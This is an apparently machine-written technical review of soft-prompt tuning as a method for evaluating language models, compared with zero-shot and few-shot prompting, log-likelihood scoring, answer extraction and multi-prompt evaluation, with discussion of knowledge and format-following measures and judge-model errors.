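A shift adapter adds its vectors directly to every layer and every position, while a soft prompt adds vectors only to the input and affects the question through attention. Gröger and colleagues compared LoRA, full fine-tuning, shift adapters and worked examples in the prompt, and found that these methods don't all work alike. On four of the tasks, the shared part of the worked examples' effect kept 42% of their gain, compared with 83% for LoRA, and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Soft prompts occupy positions before the question, as worked examples do, but are trained like LoRA.

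*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* used a 256-vector soft prompt to make a frozen model imitate a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers blocked attention to the soft prompt from different parts of the text and measured how close the model's next-token probabilities came to the trained version's. They found that 80% of the improvement remained when only the answer's tokens could attend to the soft prompt, and 33% when only the tokens before the answer could. LoRA showed nearly the opposite pattern in Gröger and colleagues' experiments on six tasks and behaviors, keeping 83% of its gain when active only while the model processed the input and 12% when active only while the model wrote the answer. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the contrast may not come from the methods themselves.

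Another attention test bears on whether the soft prompt acts as a constant shift. The researchers let only the answer's tokens attend to the soft prompt, then made each of those tokens receive the same average contribution from it in one early layer. The share of the improvement that remained fell from 80% to 28%, so much of this soft prompt's effect depended on giving different tokens different contributions. A ten-vector prompt that mainly teaches an answer format might behave more like a constant shift, but that would need its own test.

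Two findings carry over: a small set of fixed values can elicit most of the performance available from frozen weights, and a similar number of values can also store facts. More evidence is needed before extending the finding that the change inside the model is nearly the same for every input.

### Trying to translate soft prompts into words

If a soft prompt could be translated into words, an evaluator could read it to see whether it contained answers. But replacing each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest mostly gives back the tokens the vectors started from. In the mathematics study, which tested soft prompts for six models, this happened for 84–100% of the vectors. In five of the models, the vectors had nevertheless moved far from their starting tokens, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34 (1 would mean the same direction). In a high-dimensional space,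 a vector can move far from one token's embedding without getting close to another's.

The word nearest to a trained vector therefore mostly reflects where that vector started. If an evaluator starts the vectors from the possible answers, as Lester and colleagues did in one comparison, finding those answers among the nearest words after training is not evidence that training moved the vectors toward them.

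The sixth model, GPT-OSS, has a soft prompt whose vectors barely changed direction in training, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, but whose effect was large. The researchers analyzed this effect in more detail than that of any other soft prompt, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence between the original model and the version trained with reinforcement learning averaged 0.225. With the trained soft prompt it fell to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap, while the starting vectors had closed only 2%. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors may have grown or shrunk, but a reader comparing them with words would have seen almost no change.

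Describing what the soft prompt does to the output is more informative. It made "But", "Check" and question marks more probable, and "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks less probable. These are signs of the model checking its intermediate results. Researchers can test this description by giving it to the model as an instruction.

Giving the model the description of the vectors as an instruction closed little of the gap. Telling it to question and check each intermediate result closed 2.1%, a longer version closed 1.6%, and a neutral request to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. Setting the model's reasoning effort to high closed none of the gap. The description may be accurate, but it leaves out most of what the vectors do.

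The 2% figure is limited evidence because the researchers studied one soft prompt on one model, tried only three written instructions and gave no confidence intervals. They did not run an automatic search for better wording, so they compared optimized vectors with unoptimized sentences. The figure also describes a gap in next-token probabilities, and an instruction that closes 2% of that gap could produce more or less than 2% of the soft prompt's gain in correct answers.

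### Independence from instruction-following

In one respect, the mechanism helps make scores independent of instruction-following. Training finds vectors that push the model's computation directly toward the required format, so the model doesn't have to interpret an instruction like "put your answer after four hash marks". A base model that would have misinterpreted the instruction can still respond to the vectors.

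Gröger and colleagues' results suggest that such interventions work about as well without instruction tuning. Their three base models averaged 0.592 before adaptation and 0.748 with a shift adapter, slightly above the 0.746 average for all 18 models. The shared part of LoRA's change also kept 85% of the gain in base models and 87% in instruction-tuned ones. Three base models are a small sample, and the evidence again comes from shift adapters, but the results give no sign that the method depends on mechanisms that only post-training creates.

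The difficulty is that vectors that bypass written instructions can also do more than written instructions can. A written prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 166 bits, compared with 655,360 bits for the ten-vector soft prompt described earlier. Written prompts make up a tiny fraction of possible soft prompts. Some of the others may put the model into states that no sentence would produce, and the mathematics prompt looks like an example. It also needed little training, closing 78% of the gap in 40 updates, half as many as Erkan's protocol allows, though it used far more vectors and larger batches.

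How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A developer choosing a base model to post-train needn't limit the comparison to internal states that a text prompt can produce, because post-training isn't limited to them either. Someone who wants to know how well a model will answer typed questions has more reason to be cautious, since a soft prompt may bring out performance that no user could get by typing.

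## Measuring format-following and knowledge separately

To test whether ten soft-prompt vectors teach a model only the answer format, an evaluator needs separate measures of format-following and knowledge. Erkan and co-authors Bastian Boll, Kristian Kersting, Björn Deiseroth and Letitia Parcalabescu defined both measures and tracked them during soft-prompt tuning across seven models and seven datasets.

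They trained the ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from a benchmark's training split, eight per step, then used them unchanged on the test split. The dataset page for GSM8K (*Grade School Math 8K*) lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, so a run on GSM8K uses less than 9% of the training problems and doesn't need to repeat any.

### How the two measures work

Knowledge accuracy is the share of questions on which the model identifies the correct answer, regardless of the answer's format. Format-following accuracy is the share of responses in the expected format, whether right or wrong. Erkan calculates them differently for closed-ended tasks, which list the possible answers, and open-ended tasks, which don't.

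| | Closed-ended task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | The correct option has the highest log-likelihood | A judge model finds the correct answer anywhere in the response |
| Format-following accuracy | The generated text exactly matches one of the options | The same judge model finds the response in the expected format |

For N closed-ended questions, let Aᵢ be the options for question xᵢ, cᵢ the correct option and gᵢ the text that the model generates. With soft prompt S in the input, the two measures are

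K = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the option a in Aᵢ with the highest log P(a | S, xᵢ) is cᵢ]

F = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[gᵢ is one of the options in Aᵢ],

where 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. On open-ended tasks, the judge's verdicts replace the statements in brackets. The judge is Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, and the researchers designed its instructions against examples that people had validated.

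The benchmark score, task accuracy, requires both a correct answer and the expected format, so it lies between K + F − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of K and F. If K is 60% and F is 30%, task accuracy could be anything from 0 to 30%. If F rises to 95%, task accuracy must be between 55% and 60%. The benchmark score is therefore close to knowledge accuracy once nearly all responses have the right format. These limits are only approximate in practice because K and task accuracy are scored differently. On closed-ended tasks, K comes from ranking the options, while task accuracy is based on the generated text. On open-ended tasks, a response can contain the right answer and still finish with a wrong one.

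On the seashell problem, the soft prompt raises the task score from zero to one but leaves the knowledge score unchanged. The untuned base model's response scores zero for format and for the task, but one for knowledge because it includes the correct answer, 16, alongside a wrong one, 8. With the soft prompt, the response ends in "#### 16" and scores one on all three measures.

### What changed during tuning

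Overall, format-following accuracy also rose to 90–100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. On closed-ended tasks, format-following leveled off after about 40 steps, or 320 examples, because the model only had to copy a listed option and its letter, as in "A. Berlin". Open-ended tasks took about 80 steps. Their formats were more demanding and included a number after four hash marks, a short trivia phrase and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics). Erkan describes the figures in the blog post as reconstructions built for intuition and refers readers to the paper for exact numbers. "Flat" therefore describes the shape of the curves, not how small a change the experiment could have detected.

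Training on closed-ended tasks continued for about 40 steps after format-following had leveled off, and these later steps are a harder test of whether training adds knowledge. In the made-up "#### Berlin" example, the two formatting tokens accounted for about 93% of the loss before training. If the model now gives each of them a probability of 0.99 and still gives "Berlin" 0.6, the loss is 0.01 + 0.51 + 0.01 = 0.53, and the city accounts for 96% of it. From this point, gradient descent can lower the loss mainly by making correct answers more probable. If knowledge accuracy on the test questions still stayed flat, that is better evidence that training doesn't add knowledge than flat accuracy during the first 40 steps, when most of the available improvement was in the format.

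However, Erkan chose step 80 because it maximized format-following without a gain in knowledge. If knowledge accuracy had started to rise at step 60, the same criterion would have led to an earlier stop. The absence of a gain at step 80 is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose the stopping point. A fairer test would fix the limit at 80 steps and try it on models and datasets that weren't used to choose it, but the blog post doesn't describe one.

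Post-trained models also benefited. Erkan reports that soft prompts can improve their format compliance, and attributes some of their lost points to the same quirks that affect base models, such as looping. This makes sense, because developers post-train models to write answers that suit users, and few users want four hash marks before a number. It also means that an evaluator who compares a base model with a post-trained one should tune a soft prompt for both. Tuning only the base model would remove its formatting errors and leave the other model's in place. (Erkan also found that tuning narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model more than ordinary prompting did.)

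### What the flat curve implies about the method

If knowledge accuracy is the same before and after soft-prompt tuning, the measure had already detected the model's knowledge before tuning. Tuning then only makes the answers readable by the benchmark's own scoring program. Erkan, by contrast, describes tuning as surfacing knowledge that standard prompting misses.

On closed-ended tasks, an evaluator could skip the tuning and report the log-likelihood result, which Erkan agrees works fine for fixed-choice questions. On open-ended tasks, the alternative to tuning is to have a judge model read every untuned response. Tuning is most useful on these tasks because it lets a simple program do the scoring, but the evidence that it adds no knowledge there depends on the judge model.

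One might have expected knowledge accuracy to rise somewhat on open-ended tasks, because a base model that responds to a question with five more questions may never answer it. An input that makes the model answer would raise its knowledge accuracy without teaching it anything. Neither a rising curve nor a flat one would therefore prove whether tuning had added knowledge.

Gains and losses can also cancel out. Suppose tuning changes 5% of a model's GSM8K answers from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, although about 132 of the 1,319 answers have changed. The standard error of the net change is then √(0.10/1,319), or about 0.9 percentage points, so a true gain of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging over several models and datasets reduces the noise but doesn't show the cancellation. Counting the questions that changed in each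 direction would show it, but Erkan's blog post doesn't give these counts.

### Likelihood rankings depend on the prompt

On closed-ended tasks, the model ranks the options after reading the input, so changing the input can change the ranking. In an extreme case, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy fell to near chance in the multiple-choice form.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) report another example in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They asked models to rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5, and measured agreement with human annotators' ratings by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. With a short written rubric, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.539 on toxicity. Reversing its ratings, so that 5 became 1 and so on, raised the score to 0.391. With the longer guideline that the human annotators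 had used, the model scored 0.644 without reversal.

The model could evidently distinguish toxic responses from harmless ones to some extent, but with the short rubric it often reversed the scale. Such ratings would pass a format measure, since they are whole numbers from 1 to 5, but would count as wrong on a knowledge measure, even though the model had much of the information it needed. Erkan's two measures have no separate category for errors like these, which come from misunderstanding a task's conventions. A soft prompt that corrected the direction of the scale would raise knowledge accuracy without teaching the model anything about toxicity.

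Ranking also produces a winner even when the model gives every option a low probability. Janusko and colleagues note this about one of their own tests, in which the program picks the most probable of the five digits. A model that gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.0002 and three other cities 0.0001 each gets the same credit as a model that gives "Berlin" 0.9. A model that guesses among four options will also score about 25%. A flat curve at that level shows only that the model was guessing both before and after tuning.

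Written prompts also make it harder to compare base models with post-trained ones. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives instruction-tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. This is sensible because each kind of model gets a form that suits it, but any difference in their scores may then come partly from the wording.

An evaluator can test how much the prompt matters by ranking the options under several fixed written prompts, in both the cloze and the multiple-choice form, with and without the soft prompt. If knowledge accuracy stays about the same across all of these, the flat curve probably doesn't depend on one particular input. Step 0 needs its own control, because untrained vectors may disturb the model and lower its accuracy. For this control, Janusko and colleagues placed 32 untrained random vectors before the written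 rubric. In one version, they scaled the vectors to the average length of the model's ordinary token embeddings. Erkan's blog post compares tuned models with zero-shot and few-shot prompting, but doesn't report rankings under varied prompts or a control with untrained vectors.

These comparisons are easy to run once a soft prompt has been trained. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which applies soft prompts to models that process images and text, describes how to add the trained vectors to the embedding table as new rows, each with its own special token. Standard software can then apply the soft prompt by including those tokens in a question. Without them, the model processes the question exactly as before.

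### Credit for a correct answer anywhere

On open-ended tasks, the judge gives credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. This favors a model that keeps going, because each further attempt is another chance to produce the right answer. If each attempt is independently correct 40% of the time, a response with three attempts will contain the right answer 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). In reality, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the advantage is smaller, but usually not zero.

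The advantage also shrinks during tuning, since the model learns to give only one answer. In the example, knowledge accuracy would fall from 78% to 40% if tuning only taught the model to stop after one answer. If it stayed at 78%, the accuracy of a single answer would have nearly doubled. A flat curve on open-ended tasks could therefore hide an improvement, with better answers making up for fewer attempts. Erkan infers the opposite from the flat curve.

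The judge could instead score one answer per response, but the rule for choosing it matters. The untuned seashell response would earn credit if the judge scored its first result, but not if it scored the number labeled "Answer". An evaluator could report scores under both rules, along with the share of responses that contain more than one final answer, and could also limit all responses to the same length. If the curve stays flat under each rule, rambling is not the explanation. Erkan doesn't mention these checks in the blog post, but does give multiple and ambiguous answers as a reason extraction programs fail.

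### Worked solutions teach more than a format

The soft-prompted response to the seashell problem matches word for word the GSM8K reference solution printed in *gsm8k mini* (a small copy of some of the dataset's problems). It even has "sea shells" as two words, although the question and the untuned response both have "seashells".

The match has several possible explanations. The blog post's figures are reconstructions, so Erkan may have used the reference solution to illustrate a correct response. If the response is genuine, the solution may have been in the model's pretraining data, because GSM8K has been public since 2021. If the problem comes from the training split, it could also have been among the 640 or so examples, although ten vectors probably couldn't store the text after a single exposure. Or the model may have worked out the answer and produced the same wording by chance, which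 is more likely for a short solution in a rigid style. The example illustrates how the scoring works, but it isn't good evidence that the model did the arithmetic.

Changing the numbers would help to settle the matter. If Mimi picks up three dozen shells instead of two, Kyle finds 72 and Leigh gets 24, so a memorized solution gives the wrong answer. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of change in *RE-IMAGINE*. Their program translates a problem into Python code, replaces the starting values, runs the code to get the new answer and puts the new values into the original question. Other versions of the problems add irrelevant information or a statement that alters one of the original facts. They found that models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families performed worse on the altered problems, and they attribute the decline partly to recall of the training data. An evaluator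 could give altered problems to a model with and without its soft prompt. If accuracy fell much further with the soft prompt, some of the prompt's benefit on the original problems would come from bringing out memorized solutions.

Even if memorization plays no part, training on worked solutions might teach a model to break a problem into small calculations. This is possible because the 256-vector prompt in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* changed how a model reasoned, though that prompt had over 25 times as many vectors. In the seashell example, the untuned model already writes out its steps, so the soft prompt has less to add, but other models may not do this.

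To separate the two effects, an evaluator could train three soft prompts on the same questions. The targets would be the reference solutions for the first, only the final answers after the hash marks for the second, and the model's own untuned solutions, with the final line correctly reformatted, for the third. If the reference solutions led to higher knowledge accuracy than the model's own solutions, they would have taught something besides the final format. The blog post reports no such comparison.

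*How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write step-by-step instructions, tested whether post-training improved the instructions or only their format. The researchers applied the same training to checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of pretraining. Fine-tuning on examples raised the score by similar amounts at every stage, between 3.39 and 5.36 points. With reinforcement learning, the gain grew from 3.56 points at 10% of pretraining to 20.33 at the end. A gain that came mostly from format should be about as large in a weak model as in a strong one, so format could plausibly explain the gains from fine-tuning but not most of the gains from reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained models on a restricted set of topics, reasoning that a format learned on one topic should carry over to the rest.

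Both tests would work for soft prompts. If tuning teaches only format, it should improve format-following at every stage of pretraining without changing knowledge accuracy. Vectors trained on word problems about money should also work equally well on problems about distance. A larger gain in a model further along in pretraining would be harder to interpret, because tuning could have either taught the model a method or elicited one it had learned in pretraining.

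### Errors by the judge

Qwen3-32B decides both measures on open-ended tasks, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it accepts a share s of the correct responses and a share f of the incorrect ones, the knowledge accuracy it reports is

K̂ = sK + f(1 − K).

As long as s and f stay constant, the judge's errors only make changes look smaller. With s at 95% and f at 5%, a true rise of 10 points appears as a rise of 9. But tuning changes the responses the judge reads, and long, repetitive ones are probably harder to assess than short ones that end after the hash marks. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect responses before tuning and 5% afterwards, while s stays at 95%. A true rise in K from 50% to 60% then appears as a rise of only 1.5 points, from 57.5% to 59%.

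A judge's instructions can greatly affect its accuracy. In experiments by Janusko and colleagues, replacing the short rubric with the annotators' guideline raised Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement with humans on toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757. On bias and personalization, the longer guideline helped some models and hurt others. Swings this large are unlikely on GSM8K, because finding the number 16 in a response is much easier than rating toxicity. A judge is more likely to err on trivia answers with several accepted names and on mathematical expressions that can be written in different ways.

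Erkan and the co-authors used human-validated examples to design the judge's instructions, which was a reasonable precaution. The most useful further check would be to have people label a random sample of responses from before and after tuning, without knowing which is which, and report the judge's error rates for each group. Exact match is an easier check on the tuned responses. Since nearly all of them have the expected format, a program can read the final answers directly, and its score should be close to the judge's. Any large difference would have to come from judge errors, equivalent answers that the program rejects, or correct answers that the model gave and then abandoned. Erkan's blog post doesn't report either comparison or how often the judge agreed with people.

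### Replication

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Erkan's results in the four months since the paper came out in June 2026. Janusko and colleagues cite the paper but use soft prompts for the opposite purpose, to teach a model how a particular group of annotators rates chatbot responses. They trained 32 vectors on 9,615 examples and went through the examples three times, which is about 45 times as many as Erkan uses. Agreement with the annotators improved for all four of their models on all three qualities they measured.

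Part of the improvement came from correcting models that had given nearly every response the same one or two ratings. That correction is closer to learning a convention than to learning what counts as toxic. But the vectors were meant to learn the content of the annotators' judgments, and for some models they conveyed much of the task even without a written rubric. A replication of Erkan's study would therefore need to vary the number of vectors and the length of training to find where knowledge accuracy begins to rise.

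## Comparison with zero-shot, few-shot and likelihood scoring

Training a soft prompt requires more access to the model and more preparation than ordinary prompting, so it is worth doing only if ordinary methods give a worse estimate of what the model knows. Erkan reports that soft prompts significantly outperform both zero-shot and few-shot prompting. The other main alternatives are log-likelihood scoring, answer extraction and evaluation with many written prompts.

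### Zero-shot prompting

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction and a question but no solved examples. It must infer the task, the answer format and where to stop from that text alone. Erkan's zero-shot baseline consists of a benchmark's basic prompt followed directly by the question. Base models had exact-match scores near zero on most datasets with this baseline.

A score that low doesn't show what went wrong, and the cause can be trivial. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* found that a single space after the prompt's final colon often made several base models end the response without answering. Post-trained models handled the same space well. This is probably because most tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) attach a space to the word that follows it, so base models are rarely trained on text that breaks off after a space.

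Post-trained models are sensitive to wording too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 points higher with its best. It adds that the problem doesn't disappear in larger models. Meng and colleagues found that changing the prompt moved Llama-3-8B's score by up to 16 points. They also gave credit for declining questions that have no supported answer, so part of that change may come from differences in how often the model declined.

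*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of format by testing four post-trained models on seven tasks with five "wrappers", texts around the question meant to change only the form of the output. It padded the prompts to the same number of characters to reduce the effect of length. Across 140,000 responses, differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could parse the response. This supports Erkan's diagnosis, although some of the link is automatic because an unparseable response can't count as correct.

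Comparing scores across benchmarks can't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty, because the questions differ too. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) instead presents each question in four matched versions: multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. An evaluator could tune a soft prompt for each version and check whether a model's scores moved closer together.

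### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. This suits base models better, because they have seen lists of solved problems in pretraining, and continuing such a list means solving the next problem. Erkan's baseline uses three question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's training split. Base models' exact-match scores stayed near zero with this baseline too.

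Few-shot prompting can do much better than that. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual instruction with a plain template for base models, "Problem: … Solution: …", filled with worked examples. Generation stops as soon as the model writes "Problem:" again, so that it doesn't invent new questions. The paper compares this prompt with three simpler ones. The scores are average percentages over six benchmarks, five of mathematics and one of logical reasoning.

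| Base model | Instruction, no examples | Instruction with examples | Template, no examples | Template with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

The Llama and Gemma models scored far higher with the template and the examples together than with either alone. Qwen2.5-72B did well with the plain instruction, but its score fell by more than 22 points when examples were added. A smaller Qwen model fell from 61.6% to 10.8% on a set of Chinese math problems. Luan and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possibility is that nothing in the instruction version marks where one problem ends and the next begins, so the model keeps writing past its answer and the program extracts the wrong number.

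These results weaken the comparison in Erkan's study. Its three-example baseline scored near zero, which shows that one form of few-shot prompting fails under exact match. The blog post doesn't mention a stopping rule or a choice of template. Soft-prompt tuning may still beat a prompt like the one in *BOSE*, but the gap would be smaller.

The evaluator also has to choose the examples, their order and the separator between them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator can shift accuracy by 30 points. It also cites earlier work in which formatting changes moved scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. Both figures are near the top of the range, so a typical format change will matter less. But an evaluator who tries only one format can't know whether it is a bad one.

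### The gap between base and post-trained models

If base models score lower because of formatting errors, a method that removes those errors should bring their scores closer to those of their post-trained versions. Erkan measured this gap, the post-trained model's task accuracy minus the base model's, under all three methods. It was smallest with soft prompts, and according to the blog post, only soft-prompt tuning closes it. The post shows the gaps on a chart but doesn't give their sizes in the text.

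The gap between a base model and its post-trained version is hard to interpret without their two scores. Suppose the base model scores 2% and the post-trained version 6% with zero-shot prompting, but 60% and 66% with soft prompts. The soft-prompt scores are far more informative, even though the gap has grown from 4 points to 6. Erkan's results don't have this problem, because the soft prompts raised base models to about the level of the post-trained ones.

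The right gap between a base model with a soft prompt and a post-trained model is not necessarily zero. Post-training can add ability as well as format, as the reinforcement-learning results in *How2Everything* suggest. If the post-trained model had learned something new and the base model with a soft prompt matched it, the soft prompt might have added ability too.

Base models can even outscore their post-trained versions. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 base and post-trained models, with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters, using Pass@20, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 20 responses is correct. On GSM8K without examples, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems, and the post-trained version scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the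 base version solved 95.4% and the post-trained version 91.5%. The examples therefore added over 30 points to the post-trained model's score and less than 5 to the base model's.

Some of the gap between the base and post-trained models could come from how Munjal and colleagues sampled responses, so it doesn't show that post-training destroyed a third of the model's arithmetic ability. For base models, they took several of the most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily, which guarantees responses with different openings. For post-trained models, they drew repeated random samples, which may come out nearly the same if one response is much more probable than the rest. More varied responses tend to raise pass@20. The researchers left a test with identical sampling to future work. Their table for a benchmark of clinical calculations also looks unreliable in places, since two base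 models from different families have exactly the same score in six of seven categories.

Even so, comparison with Erkan's results shows how base models that score near zero when they must produce an exact string in one attempt can score above 90% with 20 attempts and a more tolerant scoring rule. Neither number measures knowledge alone, because exact match counts many correct answers as wrong, and 20 attempts give a model credit for answers it rarely produces.

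### Three examples against 640

Erkan's few-shot baseline uses three labeled examples, while the soft prompt trains on about 640. The comparison therefore changes both the form of the prompt and the amount of data. A soft prompt might do better because learned vectors elicit answers better, or because 640 examples convey a format more clearly than three.

How serious this is depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants the highest score from a short input can reasonably count the use of more data as a strength of the method. Three examples take up several hundred tokens of input, and 640 would take up far more, but the soft prompt takes up ten positions however many examples it was trained on. But Erkan et al. also claim that soft prompts surface knowledge "that standard prompting misses". To support that, they would need to show that written prompts given the same data still miss this knowledge.

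One way to equalize the data is a many-shot prompt, which puts all 640 examples in the input. At 200 tokens per example, the prompt would be 128,000 tokens long, more than many base models can process. The program could reduce the computation by calculating the examples' keys and values once and reusing them for every test question. If the full set didn't fit, the evaluator could compare the methods at smaller sizes, such as 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples, and plot both scores against the number of examples. The evaluator would also have to vary the number of training steps, because 80 steps on three examples would probably overfit the soft prompt to them.

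The other option is to optimize a written prompt on the same 640 examples. A search program proposes many instructions, templates and choices of examples, scores each on the training questions and keeps the best one for the test. This would answer the objection more directly, since the result is ordinary text fitted to the same examples as the soft prompt. The search would be harder, though, because a written prompt's score doesn't show how to improve it, whereas the gradient in soft-prompt training shows how to change every number in the prompt. Testing 100 candidate prompts on all 640 questions takes 64,000 responses. With only 640 responses, the program could try each candidate on six or seven questions.

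Both comparisons would need the same stopping rule for every method. Soft-prompt training can teach a base model to stop, but with a written prompt the evaluator has to supply a stopping rule, as Luan and colleagues did. The few-shot baseline should also use several random draws of examples in several orders, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice.

If written prompts optimized with equal data matched the soft prompt, the only reasons to prefer soft prompts would be speed and convenience. If the soft prompt still scored higher, a difference in data couldn't explain it. The soft prompt might elicit knowledge that written prompts can't, or its vectors might have stored something useful from the training questions.

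### Log-likelihood scoring

Log-likelihood scoring avoids the problem of stopping, but its results depend on how the evaluator presents the options.

Luan and colleagues compared the multiple-choice form with a version of the cloze form on checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Since the model was still learning, a good benchmark should usually give later checkpoints higher scores. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the multiple-choice form put about 82% of checkpoint pairs in the right order, and the cloze form about 92%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were about 69% and 89%. (These percentages are converted from the paper's rank correlations, ignoring ties.) A developer can't use a score that jumps around to choose between training datasets, though a steadily rising score isn't necessarily an accurate measure of knowledge.

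*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* goes further and removes the question as well. The researchers used a language model to turn each answer option into a statement, so that "What is the capital of Germany?" would become "The capital of Germany is Berlin", "The capital of Germany is Munich" and so on. The model under test read each statement separately. The program then computed its perplexity,

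PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens, and chose the statement with the lowest value. A low perplexity means that the model found the text predictable.

They compared this with ordinary prompting on 88,910 questions from ten datasets, using 95 base and post-trained models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. The prompt listed the options and asked only for the correct letter. Small models often did much worse with the prompt than with the statements. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with model size and overtook statement accuracy, which improved slowly and stayed within a narrow range. Post-training made little difference to statement accuracy, but it made prompted accuracy overtake statement accuracy at a smaller model size.

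The researchers conclude that post-training mainly improves a model's ability to give the answer its underlying probabilities favor, and changes those probabilities much less. If they are right, much of the gap between base and post-trained models comes from how well each can express what it knows. Erkan also holds this view.

The slow rise in statement accuracy may instead mean that perplexity is a poor test of what larger models know. A model reading one statement can't compare the options, and comparing them is part of how people answer multiple-choice questions. Perplexity also favors familiar text. One of the ten datasets, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions, and a model trained on human writing may well assign the misconception a lower perplexity than the truth. Perplexity also averages over every token, which shrinks the effect of the words that differ. If "Berlin" has four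 times the probability of "Munich" and the other six tokens in a seven-token statement are equally probable in both versions, the perplexities differ by only 22%. The ranking would still be right, but a small change in the probabilities of the other tokens could reverse it. In most of the models, the best and second-best statements had nearly equal perplexities.

Two judge models agreed that 99% of a sample of the generated statements kept the original meaning. The researchers call the measure a signal about controlled alternatives and warn against treating it as a full measure of knowledge.

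Their control experiment matters more for soft prompts. They scored each option for 51 models in the usual way, with the question and all the options in the input. These scores rose with model size at about the same rate as prompted accuracy, and the difference between the slopes was not significant (p = 0.58). This suggests that standard log-likelihood scoring depends on some of the same skills as prompting, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, and the two scores were only moderately correlated across models (0.54). Erkan's closed-ended tasks also list the options in the input, so the knowledge accuracy measured on them may depend partly on the model's ability to choose from a list.

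### Extracting answers from free text

Answer extraction requires less of the model than exact match does, but two extraction programs can score the same responses differently. Munjal and colleagues scored responses to Math-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a standard grader and with Math-Verify, a newer program that checks mathematical expressions. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the post-trained version with the standard grader, but 0.8 points higher with Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, which version scored higher depended on the grader, though the gap was less than half a point with either one.

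Extraction also can't recover an answer the model never wrote. In an extra test, *BOSE* used a judge model on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to set an upper limit on what any extraction program could find. With the plain instruction, the base model scored 20.6% on Chinese elementary school problems using the benchmark's own program, and only 22.7% using the judge. With the template and worked examples, it scored 53.9% using the judge. On a set of college mathematics problems, also using the judge, it scored 9.9% with the instruction and 24.4% with the template and examples.

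Better scoring of the original responses would therefore have recovered little of the difference on the school problems. Most of the gain came from getting the model to produce correct answers. A written prompt was enough to produce this gain, whereas Erkan's knowledge curves stay flat on open-ended tasks. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and Erkan's judge accepts a correct answer anywhere in the response, which may explain part of why the results differ. But the result shows that a higher score from a judge model can come from better elicitation, without any training.

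### Using many written prompts

Since no single prompt is reliable, an evaluator can use many and report the spread. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates each. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 percentage points. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread was much smaller, and the same model came first with every template. So the choice of prompt may matter a good deal for a narrow test, even if it matters little for a broad average.

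They also found no template that worked best across models. This supports adapting the prompt to each model, by search or soft-prompt tuning, because any fixed prompt will suit some models better than others.

Running every template on every question is expensive, so the researchers estimated the missing results. In the simplest version of their method, the probability that a model answers question j correctly with template i is

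P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ describes how well the template works for the model and βⱼ describes how difficult the question is. A template with θ = 1 gives a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. The program fits these values to a small sample of responses and predicts the rest. On MMLU, the method could estimate the spread over 100 templates for about the cost of running two of them in full. The simple version assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on the others as well, so it would miss a template that suits algebra and spoils history.

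The evaluator still has to decide which part of the spread to report. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a novice. The 95th percentile is the closest to what a soft prompt is meant to measure. But if all 100 templates depend on instructions that a base model can't follow, even the best of them will underestimate what the model knows.

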